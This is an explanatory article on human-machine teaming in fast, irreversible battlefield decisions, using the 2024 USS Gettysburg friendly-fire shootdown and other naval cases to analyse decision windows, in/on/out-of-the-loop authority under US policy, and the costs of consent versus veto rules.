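# Human-machine teams in fast, irreversible battlefield decisions, and the tactics that may form around them

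## What these decisions are and how people and machines share them

In military use, a human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines that share a task, each doing part of the sensing, deciding or acting. Warship and air-defence crews have worked in such teams for decades, because radars and computers can follow more objects than people can. These teams now also include drones, munitions that steer themselves, and software that proposes what to strike. Some of their decisions are fast and irreversible. A person has seconds or minutes to judge what a machine presents, and nobody can take the decision back once the weapon is on its way. Research on these decisions draws on military doctrine, the law of war and the psychology of people who supervise automation.

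### A shot in the Red Sea

Shortly before midnight UTC on December 21, 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American fighter jets. The jets, F/A-18 Super Hornets, were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was protecting. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which follows the Navy's investigation, the cruiser's crew mistook at least the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking ships in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet seconds after its two crew members ejected. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

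The fear behind the shots was reasonable. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the strike group was under fire and shot down two real anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. Fortune (2024) noted that earlier Houthi fire had left sailors just seconds to decide. Neither The War Zone nor Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports how long the captain took to decide. Both launches came between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., which is the best guide to the pace.

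The crew depended on machines to see what was in the air. Their combat system, Aegis, lets a crew monitor the airspace much as air traffic controllers do, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), and it also controls the ship's weapons. Two other systems should have helped them tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones: Identification Friend or Foe, which relies on coded replies from friendly aircraft, and Link 16, a data network over which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both had been failing for weeks. The sailors on watch did not know that the identification system was down, and they believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so the cruiser tracked the two jets as "unknown". The Navy later found the identification fault across its Aegis ships and spent over $55 million correcting the system's deficiencies.

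People also made errors. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. After a voice said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The investigators concluded that the commanding officer's decision to shoot was wrong, given all the information available to him.

Each of the two shots was an engagement, the use of a weapon against a particular target. Every engagement has a decision window, which opens when someone can first assess the target and closes at the commit point, after which nobody can call the engagement off. The length of the window depends mainly on the target's speed and how far away sensors detect it. The cruiser's crew also mistakenly targeted a third Super Hornet that night, but they never fired on it, so the error did no harm.

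### Three roles for the machine

Nurkin and Siegel (2023) argue in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* that most of the interaction in human-machine teams is with algorithms that have no physical form. Their example is Project Maven, a Pentagon program whose software detects and tags objects in imagery so that analysts know where to look first. They argue that teaming is therefore broader than the common picture of a pilot with a few "loyal wingman" drones, uncrewed aircraft that fly ahead to scout, jam or draw fire.

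The word "team" is disputed. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that it promises a companion that designers cannot deliver, and he prefers terms such as "supertools" that leave the person plainly in charge. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* keeps the word because it directs attention to coordination, but denies that it implies equal authority or responsibility. It requires, at a minimum, that a team member have some autonomy in its work and that it and the other members depend on each other. A soldier's gun, helmet or map does not qualify. The word describes the division of labor on the Gettysburg well enough, since the crew depended on machines to show them what was in the air and the machines needed the crew's order to fire.

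A machine in such a team can advise, sorting information and making recommendations while a person acts. Software that does this is called a decision support system. A machine can also act under supervision, carrying out the engagement while a person watches and can stop it. Or it can act with nobody watching, under orders and within limits that a commander set in advance, a form of permission called pre-delegation. One machine may change roles during a mission, advising while the radio link holds and acting on prior orders once it breaks.

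### The kill chain and the decision cycle

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. US forces divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. Machines are already used in all six, though to very different degrees.

To find is to detect a possible target, which Maven does with imagery. To fix is to establish where the object is and what it is, and to track is to follow it as it moves. On a warship, the combat system does much of both. The Gettysburg failed at the fix step, where the cruiser misidentified real objects it had detected. At the target step, someone chooses whether to strike and with what, and Nurkin and Siegel describe software that ranks targets and recommends the weapon.

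Machines have taken over most visibly in the engage step. In terminal guidance, the weapon steers itself over the last part of its flight, after a person has chosen the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on airfields deep in Russia in June 2025. Operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their path and continue after losing the radio signal. There is less public evidence about the assess step, in which someone checks what the strike did. The same article mentions that AI automates or advises on parts of the chain before and after weapons fire in the war in Iran, but it doesn't say how well.

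Most arguments about speed in this field rest on a second model, the observe-orient-decide-act cycle of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. A combatant observes the situation, orients (interprets the observations in light of training and expectations), decides and acts. The act changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. The side that completes the cycle faster acts on more recent information, while the slower side responds to a situation that has already changed. Machines greatly shorten observation and parts of orientation, which leaves the human decision as the slowest part and creates pressure to shorten or remove it.

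The Gettysburg case fits that argument poorly, because the crew acted quickly on a false orientation and a faster cycle would have produced the same shot sooner. The decision is also less separate from the earlier steps than the model suggests. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) treats a decision as the output of a process rather than a single moment, so a machine that filters and labels the information has shaped the choice before anyone makes it. A person who approves a strike may therefore have less influence over the decision than the approval suggests.

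### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for dividing authority describe a person as in, on or out of the "loop" of selecting and engaging a target. The US military has its own categories. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines them by what the operator does rather than by how advanced the technology is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the two sets of terms as follows.

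| Position of the person | What the machine does | US category | Core of the US definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Acts only after a person approves | Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected |
| On the loop | Acts unless a person stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages by itself, but operators can intervene and end the engagement |
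| Out of the loop | Selects and engages without a person approving or supervising the engagement | Autonomous | Needs no further intervention by an operator once activated |

The difference matters most when the operator does not respond, because a weapon with a person in the loop will not fire without a response, but one with a person on the loop will. The directive therefore classes operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, which can be easy to miss in the threefold scheme.

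The semi-autonomous category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target after launch, provided that the operator's procedures make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. Attacks on a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, qualify too, but attacks on a whole class, such as one model of tank, do not. Just Security tests this boundary with a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, so the drones search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation. The directive's wording does not settle whether a person selected those targets.

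A single weapon can move between the categories without a change in hardware. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that once the drone has identified a possible target, an operator must make the final call to engage or abort. That makes it a semi-autonomous weapon with a person in the loop. If a setting or a change in standing procedure removes the requirement for approval, the same aircraft becomes an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If the supervision is also removed, the person is out of the loop. The directive allows for this and refers to weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

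Outsiders therefore cannot tell how a force uses a weapon by inspecting it. A 2021 United Nations report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone hunting retreating forces in Libya without a data link to its operator. Some analysts called the drone fully autonomous, which its manufacturer disputes. A 2024 UK Government note places decisions on a continuum from human-only to fully machine-made, rather than in fixed categories. A decision's position depends on factors including time, risk, law, trust and the available information. The continuum is probably closer to practice, but it gives a commander no fixed limit to enforce.

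Official US policy may be changing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine, which it did not publish but Bloomberg reviewed. According to Bloomberg's report, reprinted by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop" and envisions ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms above, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes future systems and the official was describing current ones. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Senator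 Gallego (2026) responded with a letter about the risks of a rapid revision, particularly one that shortened testing or limited operators' judgment. The definitions in the table come from the directive's January 2023 version.

None of these labels measures how good the human decision is. Meaningful human control, a contested standard, addresses this by requiring that people have enough knowledge, time and power over a use of force to answer for it. The National Academies committee cites a NATO working group that divided the standard into five conditions: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. The Gettysburg's captain was in the loop, free to choose and able to hold fire, but he did not understand the situation, and his team did not know which of its machines had stopped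 working.

### Planned and unplanned targets, and what cannot be undone

In deliberate targeting, staffs choose and study a target over hours or days before a mission. In dynamic targeting, they decide as the target appears. The Truman's strikes on Yemen that evening were planned. Some hours later, the cruiser fired at objects that nobody had chosen in advance. Defending a ship is about the fastest kind of dynamic targeting. Staffs can still prepare for fast decisions. US Army and Marine Corps staffs mark "decision points" in a plan, moments when they expect the commander will have to choose, and write down which response fits which events. The commander then has less to work out under pressure, but may be choosing from a list that no longer fits the situation.

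Tactics are decisions about how a unit fights. That night, the strike group's tactic was to send strike jets to hunt incoming drones. Strategy connects the fighting to the purpose of the war, and here the strategy was to use a carrier group to stop attacks on shipping. A tactical decision made in seconds can have strategic effects when it cannot be reversed.

The most obvious reason a decision cannot be undone is that people have died; the two aviators survived because they ejected in time. A weapon may also become impossible to recall. Operators of early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American attack drone, mostly piloted it themselves but had to give up control at the final dive. An opponent may also respond. On the night of the shootdown, the Houthi volley came hours after American strikes, earlier than the cruiser's crew expected. Calling off further strikes would not have recalled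 those missiles.

Holding fire can be just as irreversible. If the objects on the Gettysburg's displays had been missiles, as the crew believed, waiting for certainty could have meant losing the ship or the carrier, so the captain could not treat delay as the safe choice.

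## How much time there is and when a decision can no longer be undone

How long a ship's captain can wait before deciding depends largely on a few distances and speeds, and a short formula shows which of them matter most. The end of the decision window is harder to determine, because it depends on whether anyone can still stop the weapon after launch.

### The defender's window

Suppose a missile flies straight at a ship at constant speed v, and the ship's sensors detect it at range R. The crew want to destroy it before it comes within range r, because wreckage from a closer hit may still strike the ship. The missile takes (R − r)/v seconds to fly from R to r.

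The crew cannot spend all of that time thinking. Their interceptor flies at a mean speed u and needs r/u seconds to reach the meeting point, so it has to leave the ship at least that much earlier. Before anyone can judge the target, the ship's computers also need some time m to track the object and classify it. The decision window W is what remains:

W = (R − r)/v − r/u − m

As an invented example, let R be 25 km, r 5 km, u 0.6 km/s and m 10 seconds. A missile at 0.3 km/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 20 km from R to r in 67 seconds. The interceptor's flight takes 8 of those seconds and the computers take 10, which leaves the crew about 48. A missile at 0.9 km/s covers the same distance in 22 seconds, which leaves the crew about 4. Tripling the speed cuts the crew's time to about a twelfth because the interceptor and computers still take 18 seconds. Above about 1.1 km/s,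 the crew have no time to decide because the last moment to fire passes before the computers have classified the missile.

The next table changes one of these invented numbers at a time.

| Change | Window against 0.3 km/s | Window against 0.9 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 s | 3.9 s |
| Sensors detect at 30 km | 65.0 s | 9.4 s |
| Computers need 5 s | 53.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Interceptor flies at 1.2 km/s | 52.5 s | 8.1 s |
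| Crew accept an interception at 2 km | 63.3 s | 12.2 s |
| Crew insist on an interception at 10 km | 23.3 s | none |

Better sensors raise R, and each extra kilometre adds more time against a slow missile than against a fast one. Faster software lowers m and saves the same number of seconds against both. Saving five seconds makes little difference to a crew that has 48 seconds, but it more than doubles a window of 4. Automation is therefore most attractive where people have the least time to check its output.

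A longer-range interceptor lets the crew fire earlier, and perhaps fire again after a miss, but it does not change the last moment at which they can fire to meet the missile at 5 km. A captain who wants time for a second attempt has to plan the first interception farther out, and this larger r shortens the window for the first decision. In the example, moving the interception out to 10 km halves the window against the slower missile and eliminates it against the faster one.

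At sea, the curve of the earth also limits R, however powerful the radar, because it hides low-flying missiles. A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 km away. A radar aircraft overhead can detect it from farther away. The War Zone reports that on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the radar aircraft over the strike group had radar problems, and the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage to land a helicopter, restoring it only shortly before the shots.

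The formula gives an upper limit on the time available. It assumes a single missile (a team facing several at once would have to deal with them all in the same few seconds), a straight path and certain detection. *Armoured Fighting Vehicle Team Performance Prediction against Missile Attacks* (2021), a mathematical model of vehicles defending one another, also assumes constant speed but treats detection as probabilistic. In its example, a vehicle's radar detects an incoming missile at 900 metres with a probability of 0.87. At an assumed speed of 0.3 km/s, the missile would cover that distance in three seconds.

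### Where the commit point falls

In the formula, the window closes at launch, which is correct for an interceptor that nobody can recall. A 1992 accident shows how little may be possible after launch. During a NATO exercise, the American aircraft carrier USS Saratoga fired two Sea Sparrow missiles at a Turkish warship, the Muavenet, about three miles away. They hit its bridge 17 seconds later and killed five people, including the commanding officer. According to Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*, the officers in the carrier's combat center had ordered a simulated attack without telling the missile crew that it was simulated. The officers discovered the misunderstanding when an operator reported the launch.

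Three miles in 17 seconds is an average speed of roughly 0.3 km/s, half the interceptor speed in the worked example. With an interceptor that slow, the four-second window against the faster missile would disappear.

The Saratoga's crew had plenty of time before the launch. About ten minutes earlier, one of the sailors at the launcher had asked whether this was "the real thing". The operator in the combat center said yes and did not check with the officers beside him. He believed it was real because he had permission to "arm and tune" the missiles, but the officers who gave it did not understand that the phrase meant a live firing. The court of inquiry recommended, among other things, new equipment that would let those officers override a firing.

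An interceptor with a data link and an abort command has a later commit point. Suppose the crew can abort it until *a* seconds before it would hit. They can then keep checking the target while the interceptor flies, so its flight time drops out of the formula and the time for judgment becomes (*R* − *r*)/*v* − *m* − *a*. If *a* is 2 seconds, again an invented figure, the crew facing the faster missile have about 10 seconds instead of 4, but only if they are willing to fire first and decide afterwards. They may waste a costly interceptor, and they depend on the link working and on somebody using the extra seconds to check.

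Such abort systems exist, and people can trigger them by mistake. In a June 2017 test, a sailor managing the data link wrongly marked the target as friendly, and the interceptor, an SM-3 Block IIA built to hit ballistic missiles, destroyed itself in flight. In combat, the same error would have let a real missile through. CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* relayed this account of the test from Defense News while the official review was still under way.

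A loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles until it has a target, can postpone the commit point by minutes. The operator can call off the attack until the final dive, as with the early Switchblade 600. If such a drone can fly for 40 minutes (an invented figure) and needs 10 to reach the area, the operator has up to half an hour to watch who enters and leaves a building. But the drone drains its battery and is exposed to fire the whole time. If it cannot land and fly again, an operator with two minutes of battery left has a reason to strike that is unrelated to the target. The operator also needs a working radio link to call off the attack, so a force has to decide beforehand whether the drone strikes or aborts when the link fails.

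Jamming can have irreversible effects, even though it looks like the easiest option to reverse. An operator who has jammed the wrong aircraft can switch the jammer off, but that does not restore a drone that has already crashed because it lost its signal.

Decoys raise a similar problem. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018), which studies how software can learn from experts in missile defense, describes how a ship's officer must choose among decoys. A drone decoy can work for an entire engagement, but an infrared flare burns out, so the officer may need several decoys in sequence to divert one missile. A decoy that draws one missile away can also send another, which was already chasing a different decoy, into the ship. The officer cannot undo that change of course by stopping further launches.

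Even turning a ship can cause irreversible losses. In April 2025 the carrier Truman turned hard to evade a ballistic missile and lost a fighter jet and its tow tractor from the hangar bay. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the loss mainly to the jet's brakes, with poor communication between the bridge and the people handling aircraft contributing.

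### What a wait is worth

Waiting is only useful if the defender learns something from it. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) examines this trade-off between time and information for interceptors in orbit that would hit a ballistic missile while its engines still burn. In its model, the defense could fire 45 seconds after the missile's launch if it took no time to decide. But the missile moves less than 10 km in altitude and range between the 30th and 45th seconds, so the defense learns little about what kind of missile it is or where it is going.

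Thirty seconds later, at 75 seconds, the missile has travelled about 70 km, so the defense can predict much better where an interceptor could meet it. A solid-fuel missile would also have burned out its first stage, which distinguishes it from a liquid-fuel one. But waiting leaves the interceptor 30 seconds less to fly, so it has to start closer or fly faster. By then a solid-fuel missile is already 40 percent of the way through its burn. The interceptor has to arrive at least five seconds before the missile's burn ends, or the warhead may have nearly enough speed to reach its target anyway.

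The crew of the second jet that the Gettysburg fired at faced this kind of choice when deciding whether to eject, which would have meant losing the aircraft. They had just seen a missile explode at the other jet, and the pilot thought they should get out, but he asked for one more second. In that time they saw the motor of the missile heading for them burn out, and they stayed in the jet. They landed safely, but the wait could easily have killed them, as the missile passed close enough to shake the aircraft.

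### How long crews have had

The best-known close call in the Red Sea came on January 30, 2024, when a Houthi anti-ship missile got within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely. The ship shot it down with its Phalanx, a radar-directed gun meant as a last defense. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) attributes this account to a senior defense official, who would not say why the ship had not used a longer-range weapon. Destroyers in the area had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, according to a CNN report quoted in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*.

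Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of Houthi cruise missiles such as the Al Mandeb 2 at around 1,100 km/h. That is about 0.3 km/s, the speed of the slower missile in the worked example. A missile at that speed takes six seconds to reach a ship one nautical mile away and more than 40 seconds to reach one eight nautical miles away. Whatever took up the time between those two distances on the Gravely, the crew would have had no time to try again if the gun had missed.

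Ballistic missiles come in much faster. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, from a CBS broadcast in early 2024, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper puts their speed at about 3,000 miles an hour (1.3 km/s). Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, says his ship detects them one to two minutes out and that he has 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do.

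The worked example left no window at that speed. The Mason has one because a ballistic missile flies high, where the horizon does not hide it. At 1.3 km/s, one to two minutes of warning corresponds to roughly 80 to 160 km. The captain still gets only about a thirteenth to a quarter of that time. Going by the formula, most of the rest probably goes to tracking, classification and the interceptor's flight. The 9 to 15 seconds is an estimate officers gave in an interview, not a measurement from the ship's records, but Task & Purpose similarly describes the crew of another destroyer, USS Carney, as having "literal seconds" to detect a missile and decide how to engage it.

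Crews sometimes had warning before a missile was launched. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded a carrier strike group in the Red Sea, told CBS that his ships would detect a Houthi surveillance drone and come under attack five or ten minutes later. He concluded that the Houthis were using the drones to refine their aim. Once crews noticed the pattern, they could use those minutes to prepare.

Preparation can start even earlier. Cooper told a conference in January 2025 that the crew of the destroyer USS Stockdale had exchanged data with headquarters and adjusted the ship's radar and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before it sailed into danger in November 2024. Defense One (2025) also reports his count of 170 Houthi attacks on US warships in 15 months. That averages one attack every two or three days across the whole force, so a sailor might stand watch for weeks before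 facing a decision that lasts 15 seconds. Attacks could involve several types of weapon. CENTCOM (2024) reports that the Stockdale and another destroyer defeated three ballistic missiles, three attack drones and a cruise missile over November 30 and December 1, while escorting three merchant ships.

Public accounts of the fighting with Iran in 2026 are mostly tallies, so it is hard to tell whether crews now have more time or less. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Naval Today, 2026) reports that the destroyer USS Spruance shot down all 16 in one deployment. In May, Iranian forces attacked three destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz with missiles, drones and small boats and hit none of them, according to the US military's statement in *U.S. Confirms Iranian Attack on U.S. Navy Destroyers in Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026). In September, Iran aimed ballistic missiles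 at an American warship twice in two days, according to *U.S. Destroys Five More IRGC Tankers After Iran Targets Navy Warship* (Schuler, 2026).

Small drones used in land warfare are far slower than any of these missiles, but defenders often see them late. At an assumed 30 metres per second, a drone spotted across open ground at 900 metres takes half a minute to arrive. If it comes over a tree line 150 metres away, it takes five seconds. If the drone steers itself through the last stretch, the attacker may be unable to stop it by then either.

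### What a person can do in that time

A person waiting for a light to come on can press a button about a quarter of a second after it does. With several lights and a button for each, the delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of choices (Hick's law), but it normally stays under a second. These reactions to simple signals seem to fit comfortably within the Mason's 9 to 15 seconds.

But in these tests the signal is clear and the right answer is known in advance. A ship's captain has to work out what the object is, usually by asking someone questions such as whether it answers the identification system or whether all friendly aircraft are back. Asking and answering one such question can take most of ten seconds.

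The Gettysburg investigation suggests that discovering an error and acting on it can take much longer than making the decision to fire. *Five minutes of chaos* reports that at 11:25 p.m. the strike group's lawyer saw friendly tracks where the display had previously shown an enemy cruise missile. This was at about the time of the first launch, but the cease-fire order came almost five minutes later. That delay was about 20 times the longest the Mason's captain says he has for the whole decision.

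| Situation | Time | What a person can realistically do |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-tank missile detected at 900 m (speed assumed) | 3 s to impact | Nothing beyond having switched the defenses on beforehand |
| Cruise missile one nautical mile from the Gravely | 6 s to impact | Stop a gun that is already engaging, at most |
| Ballistic missile approaching the Mason | 9 to 15 s to decide | Approve or refuse a prepared response |
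| Saratoga's missiles in flight | 17 s to impact | Abort, given a working command and someone who already suspects an error |
| Surveillance drone seen before a Houthi attack | 5 to 10 min | Check which friendly aircraft are up and which systems work |
| Preparation of the Stockdale | 6 to 9 h | Adjust the radar and tactics |

A planned air strike is at the slow end of this scale. Even after takeoff, the aircrew can normally turn back until they release a weapon. The aircraft for the strikes on Yemen that preceded the Gettysburg shootdown left the carrier at around 5 p.m., more than six hours before the cruiser fired.

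The errors behind the shootdown had begun in that slower period. The air and missile defense commander had not fully approved the air wing's plan for defending the group, and not every unit had received it. The Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes. Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9, which was enough time for someone to ask what else was not working.

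## Who holds authority at each moment

A person with the authority to stop or approve a shot may not respond before the commit point. The weapon then follows a rule that designers or commanders chose earlier.

### Consent and veto

A consent rule puts a person in the loop. The machine tracks and identifies the target, may propose a weapon, and waits for the person's approval. If the person does not respond, the weapon does not fire. This protects anyone the machine has misidentified but exposes the ship or unit the weapon was meant to defend.

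A veto rule puts the person on the loop. The machine does the same work, announces what it is about to engage and starts a countdown, during which the person can check the target and stop the shot. Unless the person stops it, the weapon fires, even if they are distracted, wounded or cut off by jamming.

Engineers often describe such arrangements with a ten-level scale of automation, reproduced in Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003). At level 5 the machine needs a person's consent to act, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at level 7 the machine acts and then informs the person. Inagaki holds that people keep final authority only up to level 5, so by his standard a person on the loop does not have it. Supervising a countdown also adds work when a crew is busiest. In a simulation he describes of a nuclear plant emergency, level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time,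 but level 7 put the least mental load on the operators.

Two accidents with the US Army's Patriot air-defense system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how each rule can fail. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes both. On March 24, a Patriot misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery was operating under a consent rule, but the operator accepted the identification and approved the shot, which killed the jet's crew.

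The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic engagements. On April 2, another battery displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and its operator switched the system from standby to ready. Under a consent rule, this would only have prepared the system to fire, but the battery was in auto-fire mode, so it amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to CNAS, the operator either did not know about the mode or had forgotten what "ready" meant in it.

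Consent also takes longer when several people have to give it. *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) models the 11-person team on an Aegis cruiser that coordinates a battle group's air defense. One officer decides what an object is and whether to release weapons, another coordinates the ships' fire, and a supervisor fires the missiles under orders. Each simulated decision takes up to 10 seconds for an aggressive person, 20 for a balanced one and 30 for a cautious one, limits that Calfee and Rowe set after interviewing five experts.

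The captain of the Mason said he had 9 to 15 seconds. With 12 seconds available, the aggressive person in this simulation always answers in time, while the balanced one is late 40 percent of the time and the cautious one 60 percent. If two balanced people must decide one after the other, they are late 82 percent of the time. The maximum decision times are expert estimates rather than measurements, but they show that requiring a second approval can quickly use up the available time.

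### Pre-delegation and Aegis doctrine statements

Under pre-delegation, a person makes the decision before the target appears, by writing the conditions for firing and activating them. The machine then compares each object it tracks with those conditions and engages any that match. It does not need further approval to fire, although a crew may still be able to stop it.

Some weapons have long been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions without a human trigger pull for each shot. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Aegis, Phalanx, Patriot and Harpy-class loitering munitions among them. The Navy follows a similar logic in missile defense with Aegis. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* describes the principle as centralized planning and decentralized execution, which lets commanders react in the very short time available.

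On an Aegis ship, the crew delegates decisions in advance through doctrine statements, which are rules that pair a set of conditions with an automatic response. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification, refers to people entering doctrine by hand to adjust and select the combat system's automated reactions. Few details are public, but Inagaki, relying on a 1992 paper, describes a small rule base and three modes. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In "automatic special" mode, the system prepares the engagement but a person must press the fire button. In fully automated mode, the system defends the ship without operator intervention. The names and number of modes may have changed since.

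An invented statement shows how much a crew decides in advance:

*If an object approaches from the north-east, flies below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second, comes within 20 km and returns no friendly identification code, engage it.*

The direction could be set so that the rule doesn't cover the path friendly aircraft take back to the carrier. The altitude excludes airliners at cruising height, the speed excludes helicopters and slow drones, and the distance determines how early the ship fires. The same conditions can be used in a consent rule, where the response is "prepare and wait for the button".

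The statement is only as reliable as the information behind it. A friendly jet flying low and fast from the north-east would meet every condition except the last, and it would meet that one too if the identification system had failed, as it had on the Gettysburg. A crew might also write a rule for a night when all friendly aircraft have landed and leave it active when some are still in the air. The Gettysburg's crew mistakenly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and a doctrine statement would not have corrected that belief.

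Doctrine also covers the steps before firing. In Calfee and Rowe's simulation, users can set the distances at which the team questions an approaching aircraft and then warns it, for example 30 and 20 nautical miles from the ship. An aircraft at 500 knots takes 72 seconds to fly from the first distance to the second, and another 144 seconds to reach the ship. Moving the warning distance in to 10 miles would double the time for answering questions and halve the time left after the warning.

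Somebody also has to decide when to turn on the automatic mode. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse, who observed that people are least able to manage an aid when they need it most. That is a reason to choose the mode before an attack, but a crew that chooses early knows less about what is coming.

### Limits of area, time and target type

A commander who authorizes engagements in advance can limit where the machine may act, for how long and against what. Directive 3000.09 requires testing to show that a system can complete engagements within the timeframe and area its commander intends. According to the Congressional Research Service, a system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. If the operator is silent, an autonomous weapon may therefore continue the engagement only within its limits.

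These limits reduce the number of wrong targets the machine can encounter. Suppose that four civilian boats an hour pass through an area, and a weapon misclassifies 10 percent of them as hostile. It would attack an average of 2.4 civilian boats over six hours, compared with 0.1 over 15 minutes. However, with the 15-minute limit, the weapon would also miss any hostile boat that arrives later.

A limit on target type helps most when the machine can recognize the type reliably. A munition that homes in on radar signals will not target a truck without a radar, but the signal alone does not show who is standing beside the antenna.

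US policy gives commanders considerable room to choose among these arrangements. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) points out that officials and analysts often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that the directive does not contain. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the National Academies committee also reads as not requiring real-time control. Scharre (2023) notes that the 2023 revision softened the standard for testing and training, which must now "provide sufficient confidence" rather than "ensure" that systems behave as intended. In a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that policy should define human judgment across the whole engagement process instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. That approach fits pre-delegation, where most of the judgment comes before activation,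 but it makes the quality of the conditions and limits set beforehand more important.

### What each rule costs

The best rule depends on how often the machine is wrong, how well a person catches its errors and how bad each kind of error is. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for whether a person or a machine should detect a failure, based on the misses and false alarms of each, the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. The same expected-value reasoning can compare rules for a person who reviews a machine's targets, if it also accounts for late answers.

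Take a target that the machine has called hostile, and define five quantities:

- q is the chance that the target is not hostile.
- c is the share of wrong targets that a person stops when answering in time.
- w is the share of right targets that the person wrongly stops when answering in time.
- d is the chance that the answer comes too late.
- K is the cost of a wrongful engagement, where missing a hostile target costs 1.

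With no human, the weapon always fires, so the expected cost is:

no human = qK

Under a veto, the person prevents a wrongful engagement only by answering in time and recognizing the error, which has a probability of (1 − d)c. A timely answer may also stop a right target by mistake:

veto = qK[1 − (1 − d)c] + (1 − q)(1 − d)w

Under consent, the weapon hits a wrong target only if the person approves it in time. A right target escapes if the answer is late or if the person wrongly refuses:

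consent = qK(1 − d)(1 − c) + (1 − q)[d + (1 − d)w]

Subtracting one cost from another gives the comparisons:

no human − veto = (1 − d)[qcK − (1 − q)w]

veto − consent = d[qK − (1 − q)]

A veto therefore beats having no human when qcK exceeds (1 − q)w, and consent beats a veto when qK exceeds 1 − q. Neither condition contains d. The weapon fires whether a veto comes too late or not at all, so lateness reduces both the good and the harm the reviewer does by the same factor, 1 − d. This changes the size of the veto's benefit but not whether there is one.

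Consent and veto give the same result whenever the person answers in time. When the answer is late, c and w are irrelevant because no human judgment has arrived, and the choice between consent and veto depends only on whether it is better to fire on an unreviewed target or let it go. A larger d makes that choice matter more often but doesn't change which option is better.

In an invented example, 90 percent of contacts are hostile, and the machine flags 98 percent of hostile contacts and 10 percent of the others. Of 1,000 contacts, it flags 882 that are hostile and 10 that are not, so q is 10/892, or about 1.1 percent. If c is 0.6 and w is 0.02, a human veto is better than no human involvement when K is above about 2.9, and requiring human consent is better than a veto when K is above about 88.

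The next table shows the costs per 1,000 flagged targets if half of all answers are late.

| Rule | Wrongful engagements | Hostile targets missed | Cost if K = 1 | Cost if K = 20 | Cost if K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human | 11.2 | 0 | 11 | 224 | 1,121 |
| Veto | 7.8 | 9.9 | 18 | 167 | 795 |
| Consent | 2.2 | 504.3 | 507 | 549 | 728 |

At K = 20, the veto saves 57 units compared with no human. If every answer came in time, it would save 115.

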